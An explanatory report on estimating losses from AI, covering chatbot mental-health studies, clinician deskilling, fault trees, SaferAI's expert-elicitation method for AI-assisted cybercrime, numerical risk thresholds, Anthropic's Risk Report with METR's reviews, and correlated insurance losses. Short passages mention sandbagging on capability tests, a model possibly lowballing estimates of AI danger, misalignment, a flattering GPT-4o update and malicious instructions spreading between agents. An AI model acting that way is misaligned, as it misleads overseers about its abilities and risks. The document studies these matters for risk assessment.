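Some judges and scholars have proposed awarding damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the injury. Each of the 105,000 patients would receive 4.8% of $20,000, or about $950, and the developer would pay $100 million in total, which equals the harm it caused. But Green and colleagues reported in 2011 that courts had not adopted this rule in toxic substance cases.

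The 4.8% is an average, and some users may be far more vulnerable than others. If the chatbot made hospital treatment six times as likely for 1% of users and had no effect on the rest, the overall relative risk would still be 1.05. For a patient in the vulnerable 1%, the chance that the chatbot was responsible would be 83%. Lawyers who could identify those patients might win their cases. According to Green and colleagues, a few courts have also accepted a relative risk below 2 when the person suing had other evidence, such as proof that a competing cause didn't apply.

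The formula can also miss harm that an exposure brings forward. If a chatbot brings on a breakdown at 30 that would otherwise have come at 35, a long enough study finds no extra case, although the patient has lost five healthy years. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual calculation therefore tends to understate, by an unknown amount, the share of cases an exposure caused. This matters in court, where bringing harm forward also counts as causing it, as *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes.

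### Can studies of chatbot users supply the numbers?

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. About a tenth used AI at least once a day. Among these daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. Daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms (95% confidence interval 15% to 46%).

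If AI caused that whole difference, every million daily users would include about 50,000 extra people with at least moderate symptoms. If the difference arose only because depressed people use AI more often, there would be no extra cases. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit both explanations equally well, so the true uncertainty is much wider than the statistical range. The survey also counts people who had symptoms at the time, not new cases in a year, so it wouldn't give an annual frequency even if AI caused the difference.

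Studies that question the same people twice can show whether chatbot use or poor mental health came first, but so far their results conflict. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), however, continued use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. That study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It corrects statistically for the dropouts, but everyone in it used chatbots at the start, so it can't show how non-users would have fared.

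A randomised trial is the best way to separate cause from effect. In the three-week trial reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, depressive symptoms fell more among people given ChatGPT than among people given nothing. The relative risk could well be below 1 for some uses, though three weeks is too short to show what happens after a year.

"AI use" may also be too broad an exposure to study. *Beyond Frequency* finds no link between how often Chinese university students used generative AI and their symptoms of depression. But students who used it to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more.

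Severe harm is easier to recognise, but that doesn't make its rate easier to estimate. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at a US medical centre. They found 28 patients, or 0.013%, whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. A loss model would need the rate per chatbot user rather than per patient. Clinicians may also have missed cases by not asking about chatbots. But the researchers judged that chatbots had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of the 28 cases, and many of the other patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

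None of these studies can yet supply a frequency, let alone a cost per case. A developer could get better evidence by giving a random half of its users a new feature, such as reminders to take a break, and later asking all of them the same questions about their mood. For an outcome as common as moderate depression, tens of thousands of answers would be enough to detect a 5% difference. The test would measure the causal effect of the feature, though not of the chatbot as a whole. But the developer has little financial reason to run it, because a bad result could be used against it in court.

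### Skill loss among doctors

Colonoscopy offers better data because doctors record what they find in every examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in the three months before the centres adopted it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Deskilling could explain the fall, but so could a change in the patients or the season.

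In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. This table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
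| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. This is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% range includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence of whether they kept their skills.

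These studies come much closer to supplying a frequency. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and its AI is unavailable for 2% of them. If skills fell as much as in the Polish study, doctors would miss growths they would once have found in about 12 patients a year (200 × 6%). The fall among experienced Norwegian doctors implies about two such patients, and the true number could be zero. To estimate the magnitude, the analyst would need to know how many missed growths become cancer, which medical researchers already study. A balanced analysis would also count the growths that AI helps doctors find in the other 9,800 colonoscopies.

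### When there is nobody to compare

Comparing AI users with non-users can completely miss harm to an institution. Suppose deepfakes make people doubt genuine videos, and the share of the public that trusts television news falls from 60% to 50%. If trust falls equally in both groups, the comparison shows no effect.

Researchers can sometimes compare places instead. Suppose a government starts using AI to make welfare decisions in five of its 20 regions. Over the next year, trust in the welfare office falls by six percentage points in those regions and by two points elsewhere, which suggests that the AI reduced trust by four points. But people in the other regions may have read about the AI's mistakes and lost trust too, in which case four points is too low. With only 20 regions, a local scandal could also distort the result.

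The analyst would then need to put a dollar value on a four-point fall in trust, and there is no accepted way to do that. What people do when they lose trust is easier to value. If 10,000 eligible families stop applying for benefits worth $3,000 a year, they lose $30 million a year. That figure covers only one consequence, so the analyst should report the fall in trust next to it, as with violations of rights.

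### Would the losses arrive later, as with asbestos?

Slow harm has surprised insurers before. Asbestos diseases often appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. Many of the liability policies that American insurers sold in the mid-20th century covered injuries that happened during the policy year, however late the claim arrived. Claims data from 1960 would have given an actuary little sign of the large numbers of claims that began arriving in the 1970s and 1980s, long after insurers had set the premiums.

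Tobacco companies also paid long after the evidence appeared. Green and colleagues recount that studies in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. In the largest settlement, in 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 US states more than $200 billion over 25 years. The states had sued largely over the cost of treating smokers as a group, so they did not have to prove what had made each smoker ill.

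AI's diffuse harms could follow the same path, but the known effects are much weaker. Green and colleagues put the relative risk of lung cancer at around 10 for smoking and 5 for asbestos, so the chance that the exposure caused a particular case is about 90% for smoking and 80% for asbestos. Even if AI caused the whole difference in the US depression survey, the chance that it caused any one daily user's depression would be only about 17%. Individual claims might therefore never succeed. A government suing over the cost to its health system would have a better chance.

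An insurer can protect itself from late claims by selling claims-made policies, as Testudo does. If many people sued over today's chatbots in 2045, the cost would then fall on whoever insured the developers that year, or on the developers themselves.

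## Estimating losses that have never happened: scenarios and expert judgment

Asbestos claims came late, but insurers could eventually count them. No catastrophe caused by AI has happened, so there are no claims to count. To estimate the probability of one, an analyst can start from that fact, then add what people know about how it could happen.

### What an empty record proves

Suppose an event strikes at random, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of getting through n years without one is:

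e^(−rn)

If events occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. With no events in n years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n a year. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one event would have been more than 95%.

| Years without an event | Highest annual rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
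| 4 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 |

Four years without a catastrophe can't rule out an average of three catastrophes every four years, let alone one a century. They also don't show that the rate is anywhere near three every four years, because a true rate of zero would produce the same record.

The same arithmetic applied to the phone company's assistant, where 10,000 test conversations without a leak were still consistent with a rate of up to 3 leaks in 10,000. The testers could tighten that bound by running another 100,000 conversations. An insurer can also gather experience quickly, since covering 1,000 firms for a year gives it 1,000 firm-years. Because there is only one world to observe, neither approach works for a loss that would hit all of it at once.

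The bound is even weaker if AI is making the event more likely. Suppose the rate doubles every year. Four years without an event are then consistent with annual rates as high as 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6, which add up to 3. The rate in the fifth year could be as high as 3.2, more than four times the bound for a constant rate. Better safeguards could instead be lowering the rate, but we can't tell which is happening from a record with no events.

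Murray and colleagues at SaferAI mention biological weapons as a case where a lack of attacks in recent years does set an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies to the years before new models existed, so it is little help in estimating the risk if those models let more people cause such harm.

### Building a rare failure out of common ones

Nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when reactors had not run long enough to show how often catastrophic accidents would happen. The Reactor Safety Study addressed this by treating a catastrophe as several ordinary failures that coincide. Pumps, valves and operators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, even if a reactor core never melts.

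Suppose an AI system operates the floodgates of a dam. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. Here it starts when the system wrongly orders the gates to open, which happens about once in ten years. An automatic limiter fails to block the order 1% of the time. If the limiter fails, the operator on duty misses the problem 5% of the time, and the valley floods. The expected number of floods a year is:

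0.1 × 1% × 5% = 0.00005

That is one flood in 20,000 years. The dam's owner can estimate this rate without waiting for a flood, by testing the limiter and running drills for the operator.

A fault tree works backwards from the flood to its causes. It joins them with AND gates, where everything listed has to go wrong, and OR gates, where any one cause is enough. The flood needs a wrong order AND a failed limiter AND an inattentive operator. The wrong order could come from a broken sensor OR a mistake by the AI. If those have annual probabilities of 6% and 4% and are independent, the chance of at least one is:

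1 − (94% × 96%) = 9.8%

Engineers then look for the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster. If a combination contains only one failure, the dam has no backup against it.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is the chance of that failure given that the earlier failures have happened. Suppose every failure of the limiter comes from a power cut, which also blacks out the operator's screen. The limiter still fails 1% of the time, but the operator now misses every order that gets past it, so floods happen once in 1,000 years instead of once in 20,000.

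A Bayesian network can include this link. The analyst adds the power cut to the diagram, with arrows to the limiter and the operator, and new evidence about power cuts then updates the odds for both. However, the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and an event with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

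All these methods require someone to list the possible failures in advance. This is feasible for a dam, which has known parts and one purpose, but general-purpose AI has no fixed list of uses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes classical methods as a poor fit for such systems without major changes.

### Asking experts in a structured way

Some branches of a tree also have no historical data. For example, there are no measurements of how much a future model would help a criminal gang. Analysts fill these gaps through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates with stated uncertainty from people who know the subject.

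SaferAI uses the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses the differences, each expert revises privately, and the analysts combine the revised figures. Estimating alone first keeps the most confident speaker from setting everyone's answer, and the discussion lets experts share facts that others may not know.

For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. FAIR analysts usually fix the confidence at 90% and ask experts for the matching range. IDEA lets experts choose the range first and then say how confident they are in it, which its designers believe reduces overconfidence.

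Recruiting suitable experts is difficult because few people know both AI and the field where the harm would happen. A broader survey can reach many more people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts, who needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A group that large can help rank broad types of risk, but it would help less in estimating one technical step of an attack, which most members have probably never studied.

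### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, SaferAI combined these tools into a method for estimating the harm that AI adds. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
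4. Choose measurable signs of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as those scores rise.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The second step is close to FAIR. This table uses invented figures for one kind of cybercrime.

| SaferAI's factor | FAIR equivalent | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Part of threat event frequency | 100 | 120 |
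| Attempts per attacker per year | Part of threat event frequency | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | Vulnerability | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | Loss magnitude | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| **Expected annual loss** | | **$50 million** | **$173 million** |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected loss more than triples because the factors are multiplied together. An evaluation that measured only the chance of success would miss more than half of the change.

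SaferAI departs from FAIR by counting the damage to all victims, not only the developer's own losses. It also breaks an attack into the steps an attacker has to complete and multiplies their chances of success. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the attack has a 33% chance of succeeding. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack's chance rises to 59%.

The link to benchmarks is the newest part of the method. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, which the analysts rank by difficulty. They pick about five and ask the experts to imagine, for each one, that it is the hardest task a model can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate the chance of success if criminals had that model. Suppose they answer 8% for the third task in the ranking and 15% for the fifth. If the hardest task a new model can reliably solve is the fourth, the analyst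 can interpolate a value of about 11.5% without asking the experts again.

This makes the estimates quick to update, but the benchmark score is measured while its meaning for crime is still the experts' opinion.

The work is also slow. In a scenario with ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert makes 50 estimates, then reconsiders all of them after the discussion. Murray and colleagues say one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they don't ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can't raise those success rates much.

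### Coarse bands instead of dollar figures

The 2025 proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, which adapts nuclear-style assessment to AI, requires much less precision. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. Then they assign each harm a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. Both scales span orders of magnitude, so neighbouring bands differ by large factors.

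They suggest estimating the likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse, if it happens, causes harm. With invented values of 50%, 2% and 5%, the result is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. An assessor might record this as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000".

The band reflects how little anyone knows, and it takes far less time than SaferAI's method. But if a new safeguard halved the chance of misuse, the result would be 1 in 4,000, which is still in the same band, so the band wouldn't help a developer decide whether to pay for the safeguard. SaferAI's estimate would show the halving, and the comparison between the estimates with and without the safeguard could be right even if both dollar figures were badly wrong.

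Loss bands can also leave gaps. After a pilot test, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* raised the lower limit for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because estimates of the damage AI already causes exceeded the old limit. The "severe" band still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss didn't fall in any band.

Murray and colleagues worry that Wisakanto and colleagues' systematic search could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own example of attackers, targets and attack types gives 560 combinations, which they cut to a manageable set by dropping the implausible and historically uncommon ones. A wider search is better at finding unexpected scenarios but leaves less time to estimate each one. A developer could use bands to screen hundreds of scenarios, then have its experts focus on the few that look worst.

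### Nine scenarios of AI-assisted cybercrime

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable governments. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make the estimates with AI. Nine took part, covering only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses.

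For the other eight, the researchers simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asking for estimates from each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. None of the four factors consistently explained the increase, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one.

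The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level government hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. That is possible, but part of the fall seems to come from how the estimates were combined. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises.

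For example, suppose the baseline damage has a minimum of $0, a most likely value of $2 million and a maximum of $20 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of $4.7 million. If the corresponding estimates with AI are $1 million, $3 million and $6 million, the mean is $3.2 million. The most likely damage rises by half, but the expected loss falls by about a third because the new range leaves out attacks that cause more than $6 million in damage.

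The ransomware scenario shows how well the simulated experts matched the human ones:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Quantities, such as the number of attackers | Up to 70% lower |
| Expected total loss | Could differ more than tenfold |

The close match on probabilities doesn't carry over to the total, because the total is found by multiplying the quantities together. If just two of them were each 70% lower, the total would fall to about one-eleventh. The estimates for the other eight scenarios might therefore be far too low, or the human experts' estimates might have been far too high, and there are no real outcomes to show which.

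The human average can also mislead, because a few very large values pulled it above the middle half of the distribution. If eight experts expected a loss of $100 million and a ninth expected $10 billion, the average would be $1.2 billion, which none of them expected. The full spread of answers would be more useful to a decision-maker.

Some individual answers were odd. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure with AI that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that it could also solve the easier ones.

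Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They think the results are better suited to comparing risks and deciding where to look more closely. Given the tenfold gap, even a comparison between two scenarios is unreliable unless the difference is very large. Comparing two safeguards within one scenario is more reliable, because an error in the number of attackers affects both equally.

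The figures are also out of date. The best systems in the study solved 55% of the tasks on the Cybench benchmark and 12.5% of those on BountyBench, and newer models have exceeded those scores. An analyst can enter a higher score, but the method can't distinguish between two models that both solve the hardest task, even if one is much more dangerous. Tests of other skills have the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

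### Other kinds of catastrophe

The method is easiest to try on cybercrime because attacks already happen and victims can count their losses. SaferAI believes it also suits risks from biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, but has tested it in depth only on cybercrime.

Murray and colleagues describe research on biological risk by Luca Righetti, who started from hypothetical test results, such as AI helping an extra 10% of science undergraduates complete dangerous laboratory work. He then estimated how much such results would raise the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic. He didn't predict the test results, but readers can use his estimates to interpret a real one when it becomes available.

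Experts find it harder to estimate AI's effect on attacks when the baseline is zero. If AI raises the number of attacks from 10 a year to 20, they can describe the change as a doubling. But doubling zero still gives zero, so for a type of attack that has never happened, they have to propose an absolute number with nothing to adjust. Loss of control is even harder to estimate, because there is no version of the scenario without AI.

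*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that cyber analysts share a public list of the steps attackers take, while other fields have no equivalent. Two groups modeling loss of control could therefore divide it into completely different steps. If one estimated a 1% chance and the other 0.01%, readers would struggle to tell whether the groups disagreed about the likelihood of the same event or had described different events.

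### What the estimates leave out

A scenario model includes only the routes to harm that its builders thought of. Engineers normally allow for unlisted causes by adding an extra probability, known as a leak term. SaferAI leaves this term out to keep its model simple, which sets the probability of every unlisted route to zero. If the modelled routes have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a year and the unlisted ones add another 2%, the model's estimate is a third of the true risk. For this reason, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested that many current estimates may work as lower bounds.

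SaferAI's estimates also have errors that push them upward. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their security in response. If safeguards kept nine out of ten attackers from using the model, the harm it added could be much smaller than the estimate. It is therefore risky to treat the figures as a lower bound without first checking SaferAI's assumptions about safeguards.

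Dependence between steps can also make an estimate too low. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the experts aren't sure how useful a new model will be. If it is useful, each step has a 90% chance of success; if not, each has a 50% chance. When both cases are equally likely, the average for each step is 70%, and five independent steps would give:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17%

But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. The correct chance is the average of 59% and 3%, or 31%.

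SaferAI deals with part of this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded and that the model has a certain benchmark score. It doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Linking every pair of factors would be a lot of work, since five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

A model's test score may be too low because evaluators fail to bring out its full ability, or because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Every factor that depends on the score would then be too low as well. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other single input.

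Reviewers who see a finished estimate tend to anchor on it, even if they would have produced a very different one themselves. SaferAI tested this on a small scale by secretly replacing three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer had to check, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch obvious errors, but a test with one reviewer can't show how often experts accept a figure that is wrong by a factor of two.

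Using simulated experts is also circular, because a language model is estimating how dangerous language models are. Its training data may contain the same mistakes as the human literature, and a sufficiently capable model might have reasons to give a low answer. When SaferAI checked the simulated experts using two different benchmarks, the estimates agreed to within 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates were consistent, but they could still share the same error.

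The method also tends to underestimate the largest losses, because it asks experts about average damage.

### Can anyone prove the estimates wrong?

Supporters of quantification accept most of these problems but reply that not quantifying is worse. If two experts fill in the same tree, they can see, for example, that they agree on four steps and differ on the fifth, then look for evidence on the fifth.

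The other part of the reply is that people can falsify a numerical prediction, whereas a prediction of "significantly higher" damage could fit almost any result. If a model predicts that AI will make damage from a certain crime ten times higher and the damage hardly changes, something in the model is wrong.

Testing estimates against experience works better for common losses than for catastrophes. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. Ten years then pass without one. The first analyst's estimate gave that outcome a 90% chance, and the second's gave it 99%. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a probability of only 52%.

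Even for common crimes, a rise in losses doesn't show that AI caused it, because attackers, defenders and models all change at once. Criminals also use AI without telling anyone. As more of them do, it becomes harder to find recent attacks made without AI to use as a baseline.

Testing estimates for the individual steps of a scenario is more promising than waiting to observe the total loss. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI model and others none, then compare how well they do on the same task. If experts publish their predictions beforehand, researchers can use the results to check which predictions were right. SaferAI hopes to do this for cybercrime. These studies can't test every estimate, because government hackers are unlikely to take part and participants can only use existing models.

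Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which ones affect the decision. If the same safeguard looks best whether there are 50 attackers or 500, nobody needs to settle that number before buying the safeguard. Analysts can also compare models built by different groups. If the loss estimates differ but the same safeguard looks best in every model, the choice doesn't depend on any one group's assumptions. The groups could still all have overlooked the same thing, especially if they consulted the same few experts.

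### Numerical risk thresholds

An estimate can also be a test that a system has to pass. US aviation guidance from 1988 says that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

By the 3/n rule, proving this from a record with no such failures would take three billion flight hours, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts, much as in the dam example. They can test those parts separately, and a design stays in service long enough for them to learn from its faults. AI developers replace their models much faster and can't divide a model into components with known failure rates.

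Some AI laws define how large a catastrophe must be without setting a maximum acceptable probability. California's SB 53, for example, covers risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A numerical risk threshold also needs a probability, such as "less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year".

Suppose a regulator accepts that 1 in 1,000 chance as the limit for all AI together and divides it equally among ten developers, so each gets about 1 in 10,000. If one developer believes that its scenarios cover half of its total risk, the combined chance of those scenarios has to stay below 1 in 20,000. But the "half" is a guess, because it depends on routes to harm that nobody has modelled.

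The developer then estimates the risk at 1 in 50,000, with a plausible range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The central estimate is within the limit, but the top of the range is far above it. The regulator would have to decide in advance which figure to use. Using the top of the range would be safer for the public and would reward the developer for finding better evidence, since a narrower range would be easier to keep under the limit. It could also tempt the developer to claim more certainty than it has, so someone independent should check the range.

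*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a January 2026 proposal by Krystal Jackson and colleagues for using a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a set limit. The estimate accounts for defences as well as attacks, and a result above the limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

Touzet and colleagues found that probability estimates are combined with fixed requirements in all five fields they studied: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. A fixed requirement for a dam might be that no single failure can open the gates, however unlikely that failure is. This protects the valley below even if someone has badly underestimated a probability. AI developers can't yet offer many guarantees of this kind, because they train a model's behaviour instead of designing it part by part. Touzet and colleagues therefore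 want more research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

### Judging the risk without a loss model

Leading developers currently describe catastrophic risk mostly in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, makes a series of claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it did exist.

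The report's misalignment argument is more structured than a "low risk" label. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes it as the most formal of the report's three arguments. The other two cover automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument resembles what engineers call a safety case, a set of claims and evidence meant to show that a system is safe enough. A safety case can use probabilities from a risk model as evidence, but doesn't have to produce any.

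METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

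That last doubt matters more than the verdict. An assessment that would report low risk even if the risk were high is hardly evidence, much like four clean years. The review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though METR says Anthropic made no redactions and changed no conclusions.

A numerical model would have made the reasoning easier to check. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance that misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that Anthropic prevents the harm. The chance that misalignment exists and Anthropic fails to prevent the harm is then 1% × 25% = 0.25%. A reader who takes the phrases to mean 10% and 55% gets 10% × 45% = 4.5%, which is 18 times higher. Stating the probability behind each phrase would expose that difference without requiring a dollar figure.

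A full loss model may not have improved the verdict. It would have needed the frequency of an event that has never happened and the cost of a catastrophe nobody can describe in detail. METR's reason was that the models lacked the ability to do the damage, which supports a low estimate without either number. Once models become capable enough, that reason will no longer apply and the estimate should change.

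That may happen soon. About two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR, which this time had access to extensive private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, since the threshold is meant to warn before the risk becomes high. To decide how much to spend on safeguards after such a warning, Anthropic would still need at least a rough estimate of how much each one reduces the risk.

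## Very large and correlated losses

Analysts usually start from an average loss when they estimate what a safeguard is worth. When losses can be enormous, that average can mislead even if the frequency and the distribution are both right, because it may depend on the largest loss the analyst thinks is possible.

### The average depends on the ceiling

Suppose every loss is at least $1 million and the sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, so losses become ten times rarer each time the amount rises tenfold. With no ceiling, the mean is infinite. If we count every loss above L million dollars as exactly L million, the mean in millions is:

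1 + ln(L)

Each tenfold rise in the ceiling adds about $2.3 million to the mean, however high the ceiling already is. The table also shows a lighter and a heavier tail.

| Tail index | Mean with a $10 million ceiling | $1 billion ceiling | $1 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.4 million | $2.9 million | $3.0 million |
| 1 | $3.3 million | $7.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 0.7 | $4.3 million | $24 million | $208 million |

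An insurer with a $10 million policy limit needs only the first column. At a tail index of 1, it expects to pay $3.3 million per loss whether the worst possible loss is $1 billion or $1 trillion. A government needs the other columns too. A safeguard that costs $10 million and prevents one loss is worth buying if the maximum loss is $1 trillion, but not if it is $1 billion. Past losses are not enough to determine which maximum is right, since only one loss in 1,000 reaches even $1 billion.

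An analyst can avoid some of this trouble by reporting the mean at two or three ceilings, along with the chance of exceeding each.

Three-point estimates hide the problem because they treat the expert's maximum as the largest possible loss. An expert who has the $1 trillion version of this distribution in mind might give $1 million as both the lowest and the most likely loss, and $20 million as the highest plausible loss, since only 5% of losses exceed it. The PERT formula then gives a mean of $4.2 million, less than a third of the distribution's mean of $14.8 million. SaferAI acknowledges that its three-point estimates probably understate risks with fat tails.

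### A thousand customers and one model

Losses can also become very large when many ordinary ones happen together, which insurers call accumulation. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The losses might be independent, or the firms might all rely on one AI model and have their losses at the same time. In a third case, each firm has a 0.9% chance of a loss of its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that the shared model fails and causes a loss at every firm.

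| | Independent | Always together | Mostly independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual total | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.15 million | $99.5 million | $31 million |
| Chance of a $1 billion year | Practically zero | 1% | 0.1% |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years | $19 million | $1 billion | $18 million |

The third case is the most misleading, because in 999 years out of 1,000 the insurer sees about nine unrelated claims and its records look like those of an insurer with independent customers. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 199 years out of 200. By that standard, this insurer needs slightly less capital than it would if all its risks were independent. At a 60% loss ratio, it collects about $17 million a year in premiums, so one failure of the shared model would cost it 60 years of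 premiums.

Insuring more customers makes an insurer's results steadier when the risks are independent, but it doesn't help when one failure can hit every customer. If such a failure cost the insurer $1 million per customer, an insurer with 100,000 customers would face a $100 billion loss.

AI customers have a lot in common. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by AIUC and others, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. The same report describes several ways in which many firms could lose money at once:

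| Shared cause | Example |
|---|---|
| A model provider changes its model | In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change about a week later |
| A popular tool has a flaw | Researchers found a hole in Salesforce's agent product that could have exposed customer data through every agent built with it |
| All models share a weakness | Malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another, though so far only in demonstrations |
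| A court expands liability | Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |
| Agents set each other off | Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another |

A model can cause losses across many firms even if it has no flaw. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find unknown security holes in every major operating system and browser. Mozilla used it to ship 423 security fixes for Firefox that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. If attackers had found those holes first, the victims' insurers could have faced many claims at once, including from firms that don't use AI.

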